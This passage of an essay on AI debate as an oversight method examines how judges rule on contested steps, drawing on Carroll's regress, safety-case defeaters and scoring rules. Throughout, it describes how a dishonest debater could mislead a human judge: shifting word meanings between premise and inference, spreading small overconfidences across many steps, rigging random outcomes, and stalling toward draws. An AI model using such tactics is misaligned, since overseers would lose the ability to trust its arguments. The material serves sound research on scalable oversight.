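Li and colleagues consider an aggregator useful even if it rejects some correct decompositions, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. But an honest proponent can then lose with a good argument. For instance, the proponent could count the primes up to 20 by subtraction: there are 19 whole numbers from 2 to 20, and 11 of them are products of smaller numbers, so 8 are prime. The argument is correct, but an aggregator that accepts only ranges would reject it, and the proponent would lose. Any of the other three designs would let the proponent use it.

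### How much the judge has to check

The four designs divide the work differently:

| Design | Who tests the step | What the judge decides | What defeats the missing-number argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional as a subclaim | The challenger, by disputing it | Whether one statement is true | The challenger disputes the conditional |
| 2019 objections | The challenger, by objecting to the structure | Whether the claim is better with the objection or without it | The challenger points out that 11 is missing |
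| Meta-debate question | The challenger, by taking the debate into it | Which of two answers is better | The challenger argues that 8 is the better total |
| Aggregator | The agreed algorithm, in every round | Whether the last answer is right | The algorithm rejects the ranges |

If the judge rules only on what the debaters still dispute at the end, one ruling is enough, but the challenger has to be alert to bad inferences along the way. A cautious designer might prefer to remove that dependence by having the judge check every step on the path the debate takes. In a debate with ten rounds of splitting, the judge would then make eleven rulings, one for each step and one for the leaf. The judge would also have more to read closely. Under the 2019 limits, a round can contain up to 1,000 characters of arguments and objections, so ten rounds can contain 10,000. A judge who rules only at the end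 needs to study only the last 1,000 closely.

More rulings also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, and these mistakes are independent. An honest proponent whose ten steps are all valid would lose about 18% of debates to a mistaken ruling. With a single ruling, the figure would be 2% if the challenger picked a step at random. But a dishonest challenger would look for the step the judge was most likely to get wrong, so the advantage of a single ruling is smaller than these numbers suggest.

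In August 2020, Barnes used *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* to invite outsiders to play the dishonest side in OpenAI's experiments. The judges at the time were online workers who had five minutes to judge the final round.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) make this saving precise for computations. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits (0s or 1s) into one. They count how many bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict.

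In one protocol, the debaters trace a path from the circuit's output back to a single input. The judge reads the whole path and that input, which together are one bit more than the circuit's depth. In the other, the proponent writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger either accepts them all or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two claimed inputs, then checks whether a gate of that type would give that output. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads about log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

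The judge in the second protocol doesn't check whether the gate's inputs are right, so this is a pure inference challenge. The challenger needs no other kind, because the first gates work directly on data that everyone can look up. If the final output is false, at least one gate's output must not follow from its inputs. An aggregator, by contrast, rules out faulty steps, so the challenger can only look for false answers.

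For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, reading a path takes 1,001 bits and checking one gate takes 23, 20 of which only identify the gate. The saving disappears for a small circuit. A branching tree of gates with a depth of 10 has about a thousand gates, so reading a path takes 11 bits and checking the disputed gate takes 13. The second protocol also moves work to the debaters. The proponent has to write out the whole computation and the challenger has to find the fault in it, whereas the debaters in a recursive debate never write out most of the tree.

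*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol that similarly limits the judge's work for computations that involve chance. One debater reports the probability of each successive bit. The other can stop the debate to dispute a report, and the judge then rules on that report.

These results concern computations, where the definition of a correct step is exact. They don't show that a person could rule on one step of an ordinary argument with as little effort. Someone who starts reading in the middle of an argument about icebergs has to learn what its terms mean, which is why the OpenAI judges also received the earlier rounds.

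### What the challenger gives up

In a debate that follows one path, the challenger must choose between disputing the inference, which leaves the subclaims unexamined for the rest of the debate, and disputing a subclaim, which leaves the inference unexamined. A challenger who is certain of a fault loses nothing by having to choose, because one fault is enough to win. But a challenger who suspects two faults and is sure of neither can choose the wrong one and lose a debate that disputing the other would have won.

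The 2019 rules let the challenger raise several objections, which seems to avoid the choice, but one mistaken objection can lose the debate. Suppose the challenger in the missing-number case objects correctly that the ranges leave out 11, then adds the mistaken objection that there are only 2 primes from 12 to 20. The dishonest debater can concede the first objection and contest the second, which becomes the subject of the next round. There are 3 primes in that range, so the dishonest debater wins that round and with it the debate. The challenger would have done better to raise only the objection it was sure of.

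Barnes and Christiano later required debaters to give up a little of their score to choose where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If only one is willing, that debater chooses; if both are, the rules pick one of them at random; and if neither is, the debate ends. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater can give up points several times on the way to a real mistake, because winning makes up for them. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake. Without this penalty, that debater could keep moving the debate to pointless questions until it ended in a draw, and a method that always produced draws would be useless for training.

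The charge applies to inference challenges as much as to any other, so a challenger has a reason to examine the step closely before disputing it. But the charge doesn't help an uncertain challenger decide which suspicion to pursue.

With an aggregator, the challenger never has to choose between disputing the inference and disputing a subclaim, because the algorithm handles the inference. The challenger only has to pick a subanswer to dispute, although Li and colleagues' protocol also allows an objection to arguments that are too sensitive to small errors. The drawback is that the challenger cannot object that a conclusion does not follow. If the aggregator accepts a bad decomposition and the proponent answers every subquestion truthfully, the challenger will lose even if they can see exactly what is wrong.

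## When the inference itself needs an argument

The proof that a false claim must lose assumes that the judge can rule on a disputed step straight away, but often the judge can't. Suppose a proponent claims that 97 is prime because it is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The premise is true and the conclusion follows, but a judge who has forgotten their school mathematics may wonder about 11, 13 and the other primes below 97. If the challenger disputes the step, the proponent has to argue for it.

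The obvious way to argue for an inference is to add it as another premise. In 1895, Lewis Carroll described how this leads to an endless series of added premises.

### Carroll's regress

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise ask Achilles to copy a small piece of Euclid's first proof into a notebook:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
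- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise imagines two readers who do not yet accept Z. One agrees that Z must be true if A and B are, but does not accept A and B. In debate, this is a premise challenge. The other makes an inference challenge, accepting A and B but not that Z must then be true. The Tortoise plays the second reader and invites Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

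1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing link, which they call C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise is happy to, once Achilles has written it down.
2. Achilles announces that Z now follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that somebody might not see that either. So they add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well.
3. Achilles says that logic will now take the Tortoise by the throat. The Tortoise answers that whatever logic has to tell it is worth writing down, and they add E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Until the Tortoise has granted E, it need not grant Z.

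Some months later Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count they have reached 1,001 steps, with several million to come.

The Tortoise accepts every premise it is offered. Each time, it asks only why the expanded list of premises establishes the conclusion, and no one can answer that by adding another premise.

Adding C could not have repaired the argument. If A and B entail Z, the argument does not need C. If they don't, C is false, and Achilles has replaced a bad step with a false premise. Adding C is still useful in a debate, because it gives the challenger a statement to dispute. Adding D achieves nothing more. C is about equality, and a person could honestly doubt it, but D would be true whatever A, B and Z were about, so a reader who accepts C and doubts D misunderstands the word "if".

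### Applying a rule

In a journal issue named after Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Moktefi and Abeles (2016) report that nobody published a response in Carroll's lifetime and that philosophers have not agreed on a solution in the 120 years since. The usual reply is that a rule of inference is something a person applies, not a further premise.

Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, finds versions of this reply in Bertrand Russell, Peter Winch, Michael Dummett and Timothy Smiley. Russell's version, from 1903, distinguishes "implies" from "therefore". A person can say that A and B imply Z without believing any of the three, but a person who says "A and B, therefore Z" asserts all three and infers Z from A and B. Achilles keeps collecting statements about what implies what, when he needs the Tortoise to infer Z.

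Pavese thinks this is right but insufficient, because it doesn't explain what following a rule involves. She takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. If following a rule is just a disposition to draw the conclusions the rule allows, the original question of how people manage to draw them remains unanswered. If a person's grasp of the rule guides them, they seem to need another inference: the rule allows conclusions of this form, the present case has this form, so the rule allows this conclusion. Making that inference means following another rule, so a second regress begins.

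Pavese herself argues that anyone who gives an argument presupposes the link between premises and conclusion, taking it for granted without asserting it. Her evidence is partly linguistic. If someone says "Mary is English. Therefore, she is brave", a listener can reply "That's false" to deny that Mary is English, or that she is brave, but not to deny that the second follows from the first. To deny that, the listener has to interrupt with something like "Wait a minute, not all English people are brave." Pavese also explains that adding the link as a premise doesn't remove the presupposition, because "therefore" now refers to a longer list of premises and the new argument presupposes a new link.

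Other philosophers disagree about the link's role in an argument. *Reasoning without regress*, by Rosa (2019), finds several recent solutions inadequate, including those that require the reasoner to believe that the premises support the conclusion. *Carroll’s Regress Times Three* denies that arguments assume the link and proposes that the arguer is committed to it without claiming it.

A debate can leave open whether Pavese's view or the commitment view is right, because on both views an arguer has to answer for a link they never stated. A proponent therefore can't dismiss a challenge to the inference by saying that they asserted only the subclaims. Rules that allow challenges only to premises let the challenger reject a subclaim ("That's false") but not object to the unstated link ("Wait a minute").

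Boghossian's dilemma is less of a problem here too. A debate needs a judge who accepts good small steps and rejects bad ones, and a developer can test for that without knowing how the judge does it. The second half of the dilemma still matters in practice, because however many rules of logic the judge's instructions contain, the judge has to see that a rule fits the case.

### What the judge can settle directly

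A debate has a judge who can end the regress, unlike the dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. At a leaf, the judge applies the inference instead of asking for another premise. If the challenger disputes D as the Tortoise would, the proponent can ask for a ruling at once, and the challenger loses.

The rules can also stop a challenger from moving their objection to earlier and earlier steps of an argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other replies that this lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. Because the challenger called the lemma the *first* mistake, they cannot then reject the theorem or anything it rests on.

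A recursive debate may end in a step about things the judge has never heard of. In one example, the debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but one of them denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that its uniqueness follows from what the debaters agreed on.

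The judge can manage this partly because the debaters have granted the premises, so the judge doesn't have to find out whether left adjoints really are unique. Barnes and colleagues similarly told their judges to take as true any claim that both debaters accepted. Each term also has to keep the same meaning throughout. Mathematicians usually call a thing unique if any two versions of it are equivalent in a precise sense, which causes no problem as long as "unique" means that in every line.

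Everything the step depends on must also be written down. In the OpenAI debates, a debater could give a number to a passage and cite it later, and the judge could trust that the number stood for exactly that text. Finally, the step must be small enough for the judge to take in as a whole, and how small that is depends on the judge. The argument about 97 fits on one line, and a mathematician would accept it immediately, but it contains two pieces of reasoning that another judge would need to see separately.

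Irving and colleagues expected their example to leave readers uneasy. They did not know whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They also imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow any three in a row but not the whole debate. In theory such a judge is still powerful, but they suspected that people would make more mistakes when judging this way.

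### Inserting an intermediate conclusion

A proponent who copied Achilles would defend the step about 97 by saying that 97 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, that if this is so then it is prime, and that it is therefore prime. This is correct, but it doesn't help the judge tell whether the step is good, because a bad step can be defended in the same way. For example, a proponent could give the same defence for the claim that 91 is prime because it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is false because 91 is 7 × 13.

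A debater can defend the inference more usefully by adding an intermediate conclusion, M, and arguing from A to M and then from M to Z. A is the original premise about 2, 3, 5 and 7, M is the statement that no number from 2 to 9 divides 97, and Z is the claim that 97 is prime.

- From A to M: every number from 2 to 9 is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7. If one of them divided 97, then 2, 3, 5 or 7 would divide it too.
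- From M to Z: if 97 were the product of two smaller whole numbers, M would require both to be at least 10. But 10 × 10 is already 100.

The judge can check either step without testing 11 or 13.

The same split shows where the argument about 91 goes wrong. The step from A to M fails because 7 is not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, though the step from M to Z still works because 91 is less than 100.

If A entails M and M entails Z, then A entails Z. So if the step from A to Z is invalid, at least one of the two smaller steps is invalid too, whatever M is. The earlier proof depends on this when a disputed step is too large for the judge to rule on. The challenger disputes an invalid smaller step, and this continues until the judge can see the failure.

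An intermediate conclusion can also help with the iceberg. If asked for an M, the proponent might say that the ice and the air together now push aside more water than before. If the tub was full, M implies that it overflows. But M doesn't follow from the premise, which is only about the ice, so the challenger can dispute the step from the premise to M.

An M that is nearly the same as Z makes little progress, because almost all the difficulty stays in the step from A to M. A proponent could waste rounds this way, but if the challenger wins whenever the judge can't decide, running out of rounds hurts only the proponent. An honest proponent who can't think of a good M loses in the same way.

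### Halving a computation

A computation always has a good M, which is its state at the halfway point. Irving and colleagues halve a computation the same way they halve a range of primes. The proponent gives the result after *n* steps and after *n*/2 steps, and the halving continues until the debaters disagree about a single step.

A machine stores one digit, starting at 1. At each step, it multiplies the digit by 3 and keeps only the last digit of the result. The digit returns to 1 every four steps (1, 3, 9, 7, 1), so it is 1 after 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps. A dishonest proponent claims that it is 7.

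| Round | Digit the proponent gives for halfway | Claim the challenger disputes | Steps in the disputed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 becomes 7 | 524,288 |
| 2 to 18 | 1 each time | 1 becomes 7 | 262,144, halving down to 4 |
| 19 | 9 | 9 becomes 7 | 2 |
| 20 | 7 | 7 becomes 7 | 1 |

After 20 rounds the judge multiplies 7 by 3, gets 21, and sees that the machine would store 1. The proponent could have given different halfway digits, but that would only have moved the error to another step.

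Every subclaim in this debate describes a transition, in which a machine that stores one digit will store a certain other digit a given number of steps later. Each subclaim is both a statement about the machine and an inference from the earlier state to the later one. A challenger who denies that 9 becomes 7 in two steps is denying a premise and also denying that the later state follows from the earlier one, so the distinction between a premise challenge and an inference challenge nearly disappears.

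The remaining step, the inference that joins the two halves, is valid if the first half ends in the state where the second begins and their lengths add up to the length of the whole. Anyone can check that at a glance, and an aggregator could check it automatically.

### Why ordinary arguments split less cleanly

The halfway state of a computation contains everything the second half needs, but ordinary arguments seldom have a point like that. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing between Alaska and Bali, the proponent can first establish that the passport will arrive in time, but the last step still has to weigh the passport, the weather and the beaches against one another all at once. Unlike a count of primes, this weighing has no subtotals to serve as natural intermediate conclusions. Irving and colleagues note that a debater can summarise the evidence and let the other attack any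 part of the summary. This works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general.

Even a computation is hard to split in half if its state is too large to describe exactly. Barnes and colleagues point out that a vague description of the halfway state may seem to fit both halves even if no precise state does.

Splitting an argument into shorter ones doesn't help much when the judge doesn't know the method of reasoning. A long argument from probabilities divides into shorter arguments from probabilities, and a judge who doesn't understand probability can't rule on those either. The proponent would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound. Irving and colleagues warned that this might be impossible for methods unfamiliar to people.

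Chance causes a different problem. Suppose a process consists of fair coin tosses, and a proponent claims that a million in a row came up heads. Repeatedly halving the claim leads to a single toss that came up heads, which is plausible. Irving and colleagues observed that a dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. They left open what rules would prevent this. An everyday argument can have the same weakness when each of its steps is likely but none is certain.

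## Subclaims that support a claim without guaranteeing it

Suppose a proponent claims that a company can shut down its AI system within a day, because its staff did so in each of the last ten drills. The drills are good evidence for the claim but don't guarantee it, since the staff could still fail in a real emergency. Most arguments about medicine, law or the behaviour of AI systems also support their conclusions without guaranteeing them.

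If the judge requires the subclaims to entail the claim, a dishonest challenger can win by disputing the inference. The challenger can object that an earthquake might cut off the building on the day. If the proponent adds that the building can withstand earthquakes, the challenger can raise floods instead. Honest arguments from evidence would keep losing, and a system trained this way would learn to raise remote possibilities.

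A judge who accepts any step that makes the claim very likely will accept some invalid decompositions. Suppose a proponent counts the primes up to a million in two ranges that leave out one number. Fewer than 8% of the numbers up to a million are prime, so a judge who knows only that one is missing might be 92% sure that the total is right. But the proponent chose which number to leave out, and a dishonest proponent would choose a prime. A challenger who saw the gap but couldn't tell whether the missing number was prime would lose, though the same challenge would succeed if the judge required the subclaims to entail the claim.

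The judge needs a standard for dismissing the earthquake objection while taking seriously the objection that the staff knew the date of every drill. The definition of entailment can't separate the two, because each describes a way for the subclaims to be true and the claim false.

### Undercutting evidence and warrants

The philosopher John Pollock studied reasoning in which new information can spoil a good argument. He called such information a *defeater* and distinguished two kinds. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that it is not red, such as a factory label marked "white". An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the object's appearance is not a reliable guide to its colour, such as the fact that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

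Engineers use these terms for objections to safety arguments. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a scheme with a third kind, the *undermining* defeater, which attacks the evidence itself. All three can arise in the debate about drills:

| Objection | Kind of defeater | Challenge in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff falsified two of the ten drill records | Undermining | Premise challenge |
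| Staff knew the date of every drill | Undercutting | Inference challenge |
| A real shutdown last month took three days | Rebutting | No exact match |

A challenger who mentions last month's shutdown can reject the claim while accepting that all ten drills succeeded, and even that drills are usually good evidence. This would be impossible if the step were valid, because a false conclusion would mean that a subclaim was false too. New facts can't make a valid step invalid, but they can make a strong step weak, so debates about ordinary evidence have to let the challenger bring in facts that the proponent left out. The rules could treat this as an inference challenge, on the ground that the drills and the shutdown together don't establish the claim. But the judge would then have to weigh evidence on both sides, which is harder than checking whether one statement follows from others.

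The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the link a *warrant*, meaning a general rule that permits the move from evidence to conclusion. Here it might be "a procedure that works in repeated drills will usually work when needed". An inference challenge can dispute the warrant or deny that it applies. The objection about known dates does the second, since it denies only that these drills are the right kind. The associated conditional doesn't distinguish the two kinds of challenge, because it mentions only these drills and this claim. Since the warrant includes the word "usually", a challenger can prove the conclusion false without finding anything wrong with the warrant.

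The boundary between the two challenges also depends on how someone writes the argument. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) notes that an uncertain premise can be written as a rule with an empty "if" part. Denying a premise then becomes a special case of undercutting a rule.

### Adding the missing premise

A proponent can try to restore entailment by stating whatever the argument left out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend this for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that an engineered system is safe or reliable. They want each step to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". A deductive step guarantees its conclusion. If the subclaims don't guarantee the claim, the engineer adds a *side claim* so that together they do. In one of their examples, the subclaims are that the method of judging test results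 and the test procedure are both sound, and that the engineers tested the actual software. These show that the testing as a whole is sound only if nothing else could have made it unsound, so the side claim is that there are no other threats.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an invented AI developer. The claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. Three subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and emergency shutdown. Even if each activity finishes on time, the total could exceed seven days if staff wait between one and the next. The side claim is that staff carry out the activities in sequence without delay. Together, the four statements entail the seven-day claim. A challenger who suspects a delay can dispute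 the side claim like any other premise.

This addition loses nothing. It turns a vague worry about the step into a definite statement, which the proponent can support with evidence about staffing. The difficulty comes one level down, where Barrett and colleagues support the shutdown subclaim with successful tests of the emergency protocol. Their side claim there is that the tests were representative of real conditions, and their example of a defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. But even representative tests don't guarantee that the protocol will work next time. A proponent who wanted a guarantee could try one of these premises:

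- *If the tests succeeded, the protocol will work in a real attack.* This is the associated conditional, so defending it means defending the original step.
- *The protocol will work in any real attack.* This guarantees the conclusion without the tests, which no longer contribute anything.
- *The protocol will work unless something unusual happens, and nothing unusual will happen.* The challenger can bring back the earthquake to dispute the second half.

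Adding a premise to close the gap between the subclaims and the claim makes the step valid but leaves the uncertainty unchanged. It also hides how strong the evidence was, because an argument based on ten tests now looks the same as an argument based on one. A challenger who thinks the tests are good evidence but not enough has to deny the new premise outright.

Barrett and colleagues require deductive steps to be valid, but they accept inductive steps, which only make a conclusion probable, if those steps meet a threshold set in advance. A debate could do the same by using valid steps to split a claim as far as possible, then asking the judge at each leaf whether the evidence is strong enough. The proof that a false claim must lose would then apply to the splitting but not to the judge's decisions about the evidence.

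### Writing down why a step holds

Other engineering notations keep the reason for a step separate from its premises. In the diagrams in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), a parallelogram contains the strategy for supporting a claim, and an oval marked "J" contains the justification for that strategy. If nobody states a justification, the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined". Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used standard, also has symbols for objections. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that a reviewer can draw a challenge to part of an argument and mark a relationship in it as defeated.

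In the drill debate, a separate justification would let an honest proponent explain up front that the drills were unannounced, but it wouldn't stop the challenger from mentioning earthquakes. To do that, the rules need some measure of how much an objection matters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that reviewers record a reason and a severity for every defeater, and that anyone who dismisses one record why. A challenger who had to state the severity of the earthquake objection would have to admit that it barely affects the claim.

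Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for when to stop is that a belief is justified once people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Under this standard, debaters can ignore the possibility of an earthquake in most debates, though perhaps not in one about a system whose failure could kill thousands. Debaters therefore need to know how the answer will be used before they can tell which objections are pedantic.

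Safety engineering and debate also differ in how they treat unresolved objections. In the process that Barrett and colleagues describe, if nobody can confirm or refute an objection, the claim it concerns stays "unsupported", and so does every claim above it. A company can follow this rule because it can postpone a release while its staff investigate. In a debate, any challenger who found an objection that nobody could refute would win under this rule.

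### Comparing answers and scoring probabilities

OpenAI changed the judge's task from deciding whether a claim is true to deciding which of two answers is better, which makes pedantic objections less rewarding. An earthquake could stop a company from shutting a system down within a day, but that possibility doesn't make "the company can't shut the system down within a day" the better answer. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues gave less protection against such objections. Adding a remote exception does make a claim slightly more accurate, so a judge could reject the objection only as unhelpful.

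But picking the better answer creates a new problem when the answers are probabilities. Barnes and Christiano imagine a claim to which the honest debater assigns 98% and the dishonest debater 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training for wins would teach overconfidence.

Their remedy was a *proper scoring rule*, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be the case. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better:

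| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average, if 98% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.91 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater still does slightly better 98% of the time, but loses so much in the other 2% that honesty pays on average.

The rule works only if the judge's confidence is accurate enough. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. The honest answer has the better expected score only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics arguments, where the largest disagreement at the leaves was between about 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was "probably unreasonable".

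Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong result when answers depend on each other. In the earlier argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, the dishonest debater claims that it has none up to a number X and none above X. An honest debater who can't factor the number might give each claim a 50% chance. Multiplying these figures gives a 25% chance that both claims are true, but the honest debater knows that at least one is false.

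To solve this, Barnes and Christiano introduced their rule of conditioning on earlier answers. The honest debater gives the first claim 50%, then gives the second 0% on the assumption that the first is true. Multiplying the two probabilities now gives the right result, zero. The rule also gives the debaters a definite question to argue about, namely whether the number must have a factor above X if it has none up to X. The honest debater can argue that it must by showing that the number has factors, without finding any.

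### How small doubts add up

A judge can be right to find every step of an argument convincing and still be wrong to trust its conclusion. If an argument has 20 independent steps and each has a 98% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the steps aren't independent, the chance may be different, but it is still at least 60%, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the 20 individual 2% chances, which is 40%.

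Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, which depends on seven uncertain components, requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expected this to be extremely difficult, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of a full safety case. They also cited interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively.

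In a recursive debate, the challenger can take only one of the 20 steps to the judge. The judge finds that step 98% likely to hold and rules for the proponent. The judge would have ruled the same way on any of the others. Nobody has made a mistake, but nobody could tell from the ruling that the conclusion has a one in three chance of lacking support.

Conditional probabilities can solve part of this problem. Suppose the proponent must give each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold, and cannot give the conclusion a probability higher than the product of the steps' probabilities. A proponent who overstates the conclusion's probability must then overstate the probability of at least one step, which the challenger can dispute. This is the earlier proof with overstated probabilities in place of false subclaims.

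However, the proponent can spread the overstatement across many steps. Claiming 99.7% for each step instead of 98% is enough to raise the overall figure from 67% to 95%. The challenger may know that every figure is too high, but the judge has to be able to tell 98% from 99.7%. The problem is worse in larger trees. Ten rounds of two-way splitting produce 1,024 leaves, and if they are independent, each needs a probability of about 99.995% for there to be a 95% chance that all of them are true. At 99.9% each, that chance is only 36%.

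Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, any of which would be enough. If two independent arguments each have a 67% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. But listing both as subclaims weakens the proponent's case, because the challenger can win by defeating either. The proponent has to claim instead that *at least one* succeeds, much as a claim can rest on what most published papers found. The challenger then has to defeat both, which is awkward in a debate that follows a single path.

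### Objections to objections

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposed a debate that doesn't use decompositions. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns objecting to each other's last statement. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new statement, assuming nobody will defeat it later. A debater whose objection seems decisive gains one point, and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gains nothing.

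In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work every day instead. This convinces the judge. The first debater replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, the second debater concedes, and each debater finishes on −1.

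In this format, neither debater has to say whether an objection concerns a premise or an inference. The second debater can easily raise a consideration that the first left out, and the judge can dismiss a pedantic objection as unconvincing.

Demski's main assumption is that every bad argument has a flaw that someone can explain to the judge. If the explanation is itself a bad argument, someone can explain its flaw too, and so on. A commenter said this isn't quite enough, because the judge must also see that the explanation applies to the argument. The proposal also has a narrower reach than recursive debate. Demski could see why it would work for answers with a short supporting argument that a person can check, but was unsure about answers that depend on a huge tree of claims.

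The uneven scores were meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose such a debater can gain a point with a false but convincing objection, which the opponent will expose unless the debate stops first. Let *p* be the chance that it stops. If the debater loses one point when exposed, the expected gain from lying is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, which is positive whenever the debate might stop. If the debater loses two points, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half.

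Rohin Shah questioned this scoring in the comments. If every argument, including every honest one, has a convincing dishonest reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can favour honesty. The two-point penalty can even protect a liar. An opponent who exposes the first debater's lie gains one point but may lose two to another convincing lie, so conceding at once may be safer. Shah concluded that debate has to assume that debaters can't always find convincing dishonest replies.

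Demski conceded that there was little argument for the uneven scores and added a note to the essay saying so, but did not accept Shah's assumption. Demski thought it safer to suppose that the right words could persuade a person to reject almost anything. Demski preferred to assume only that dishonest objections are harder to find during training than honest ones, and admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this.

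Shah also withdrew his claim that Demski's assumption implied the weak version of factored cognition, in which every correct answer has a tree of reasons that a person can verify. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The correct answer might be fish, but no argument could show it.

The exchange also included an example of why a challenger should have to say what is wrong. One debater argues that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking the sum into smaller ones. The other replies that it must be 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 is one less. The second debater doesn't know which of the first's assumptions is false, but insists that one of them must be. If the debate then moves to the second debater's argument, that debater can defend each false sum with another false sum and never reach a leaf. Shah preferred rules that make each debater dispute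 a particular part of the other's argument.

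## Words that change meaning between the premise and the inference

When a challenger disputes one part of an argument, the proponent learns which part needs defending. A dishonest proponent can then change what the argument means.

Suppose the argument is "X; if X, then Y; so Y", and X has two reasonable readings. One is true but doesn't imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. The proponent claims to have meant the first reading if the challenger denies X, and the second if the challenger denies that Y follows. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a person argues for a bold position and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

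The argument isn't sound on either reading, but both challenges fail because a recursive debate follows a single path. Once the challenger disputes X, the remaining rounds are about X, and the proponent never has to show that X, in the sense they have just defended, implies Y. Adding the associated conditional to the list of subclaims doesn't help, because the conditional repeats X word for word and the proponent can give X a different reading there.

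### The primes and the iceberg

In the earlier example from Barnes and colleagues, the proponent falsely claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, and supports this by counting 3 up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". The count of 3 is correct, so whether the error is in the count of 2 or in adding the two counts depends on whether "between" includes 5.

The iceberg argument, that the tub overflows because the iceberg's displacement increases when its trapped air escapes, works in the same way. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the iceberg displaces 90 litres both before and after the air escapes. At first, the ice displaces 70 of those litres and trapped air below the waterline displaces the other 20. Once water has filled the hole, the ice displaces all 90.

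| Phrase | Reading | Is the premise true? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Between 5 and 10" | Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 are prime | No, 5 counts twice |
| "Between 5 and 10" | Excludes 5 | No, only 7 is prime | Yes |
| "Its displacement" | Ice alone | Yes, it rises from 70 to 90 litres | No, this leaves out the air |
| "Its displacement" | Ice and air | No, it stays at 90 litres | Yes |

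The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. In the iceberg case, they could say that the proponent first needed the total displacement to rise but is now defending only a rise in the ice's share. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The explanation takes up much of a short message, and the judge has to compare two rounds of the debate. The researchers expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy to understand.

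### Why asking for a definition is not always enough

If a phrase has only two readings, the challenger can ask the proponent to pick one and then decide what to dispute. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" has more than two. It could mean the space the ice takes up below the waterline or the water its weight pushes aside, and it could include displaced air as well as water. A definition that rules out some of these readings may contain words that also need defining.

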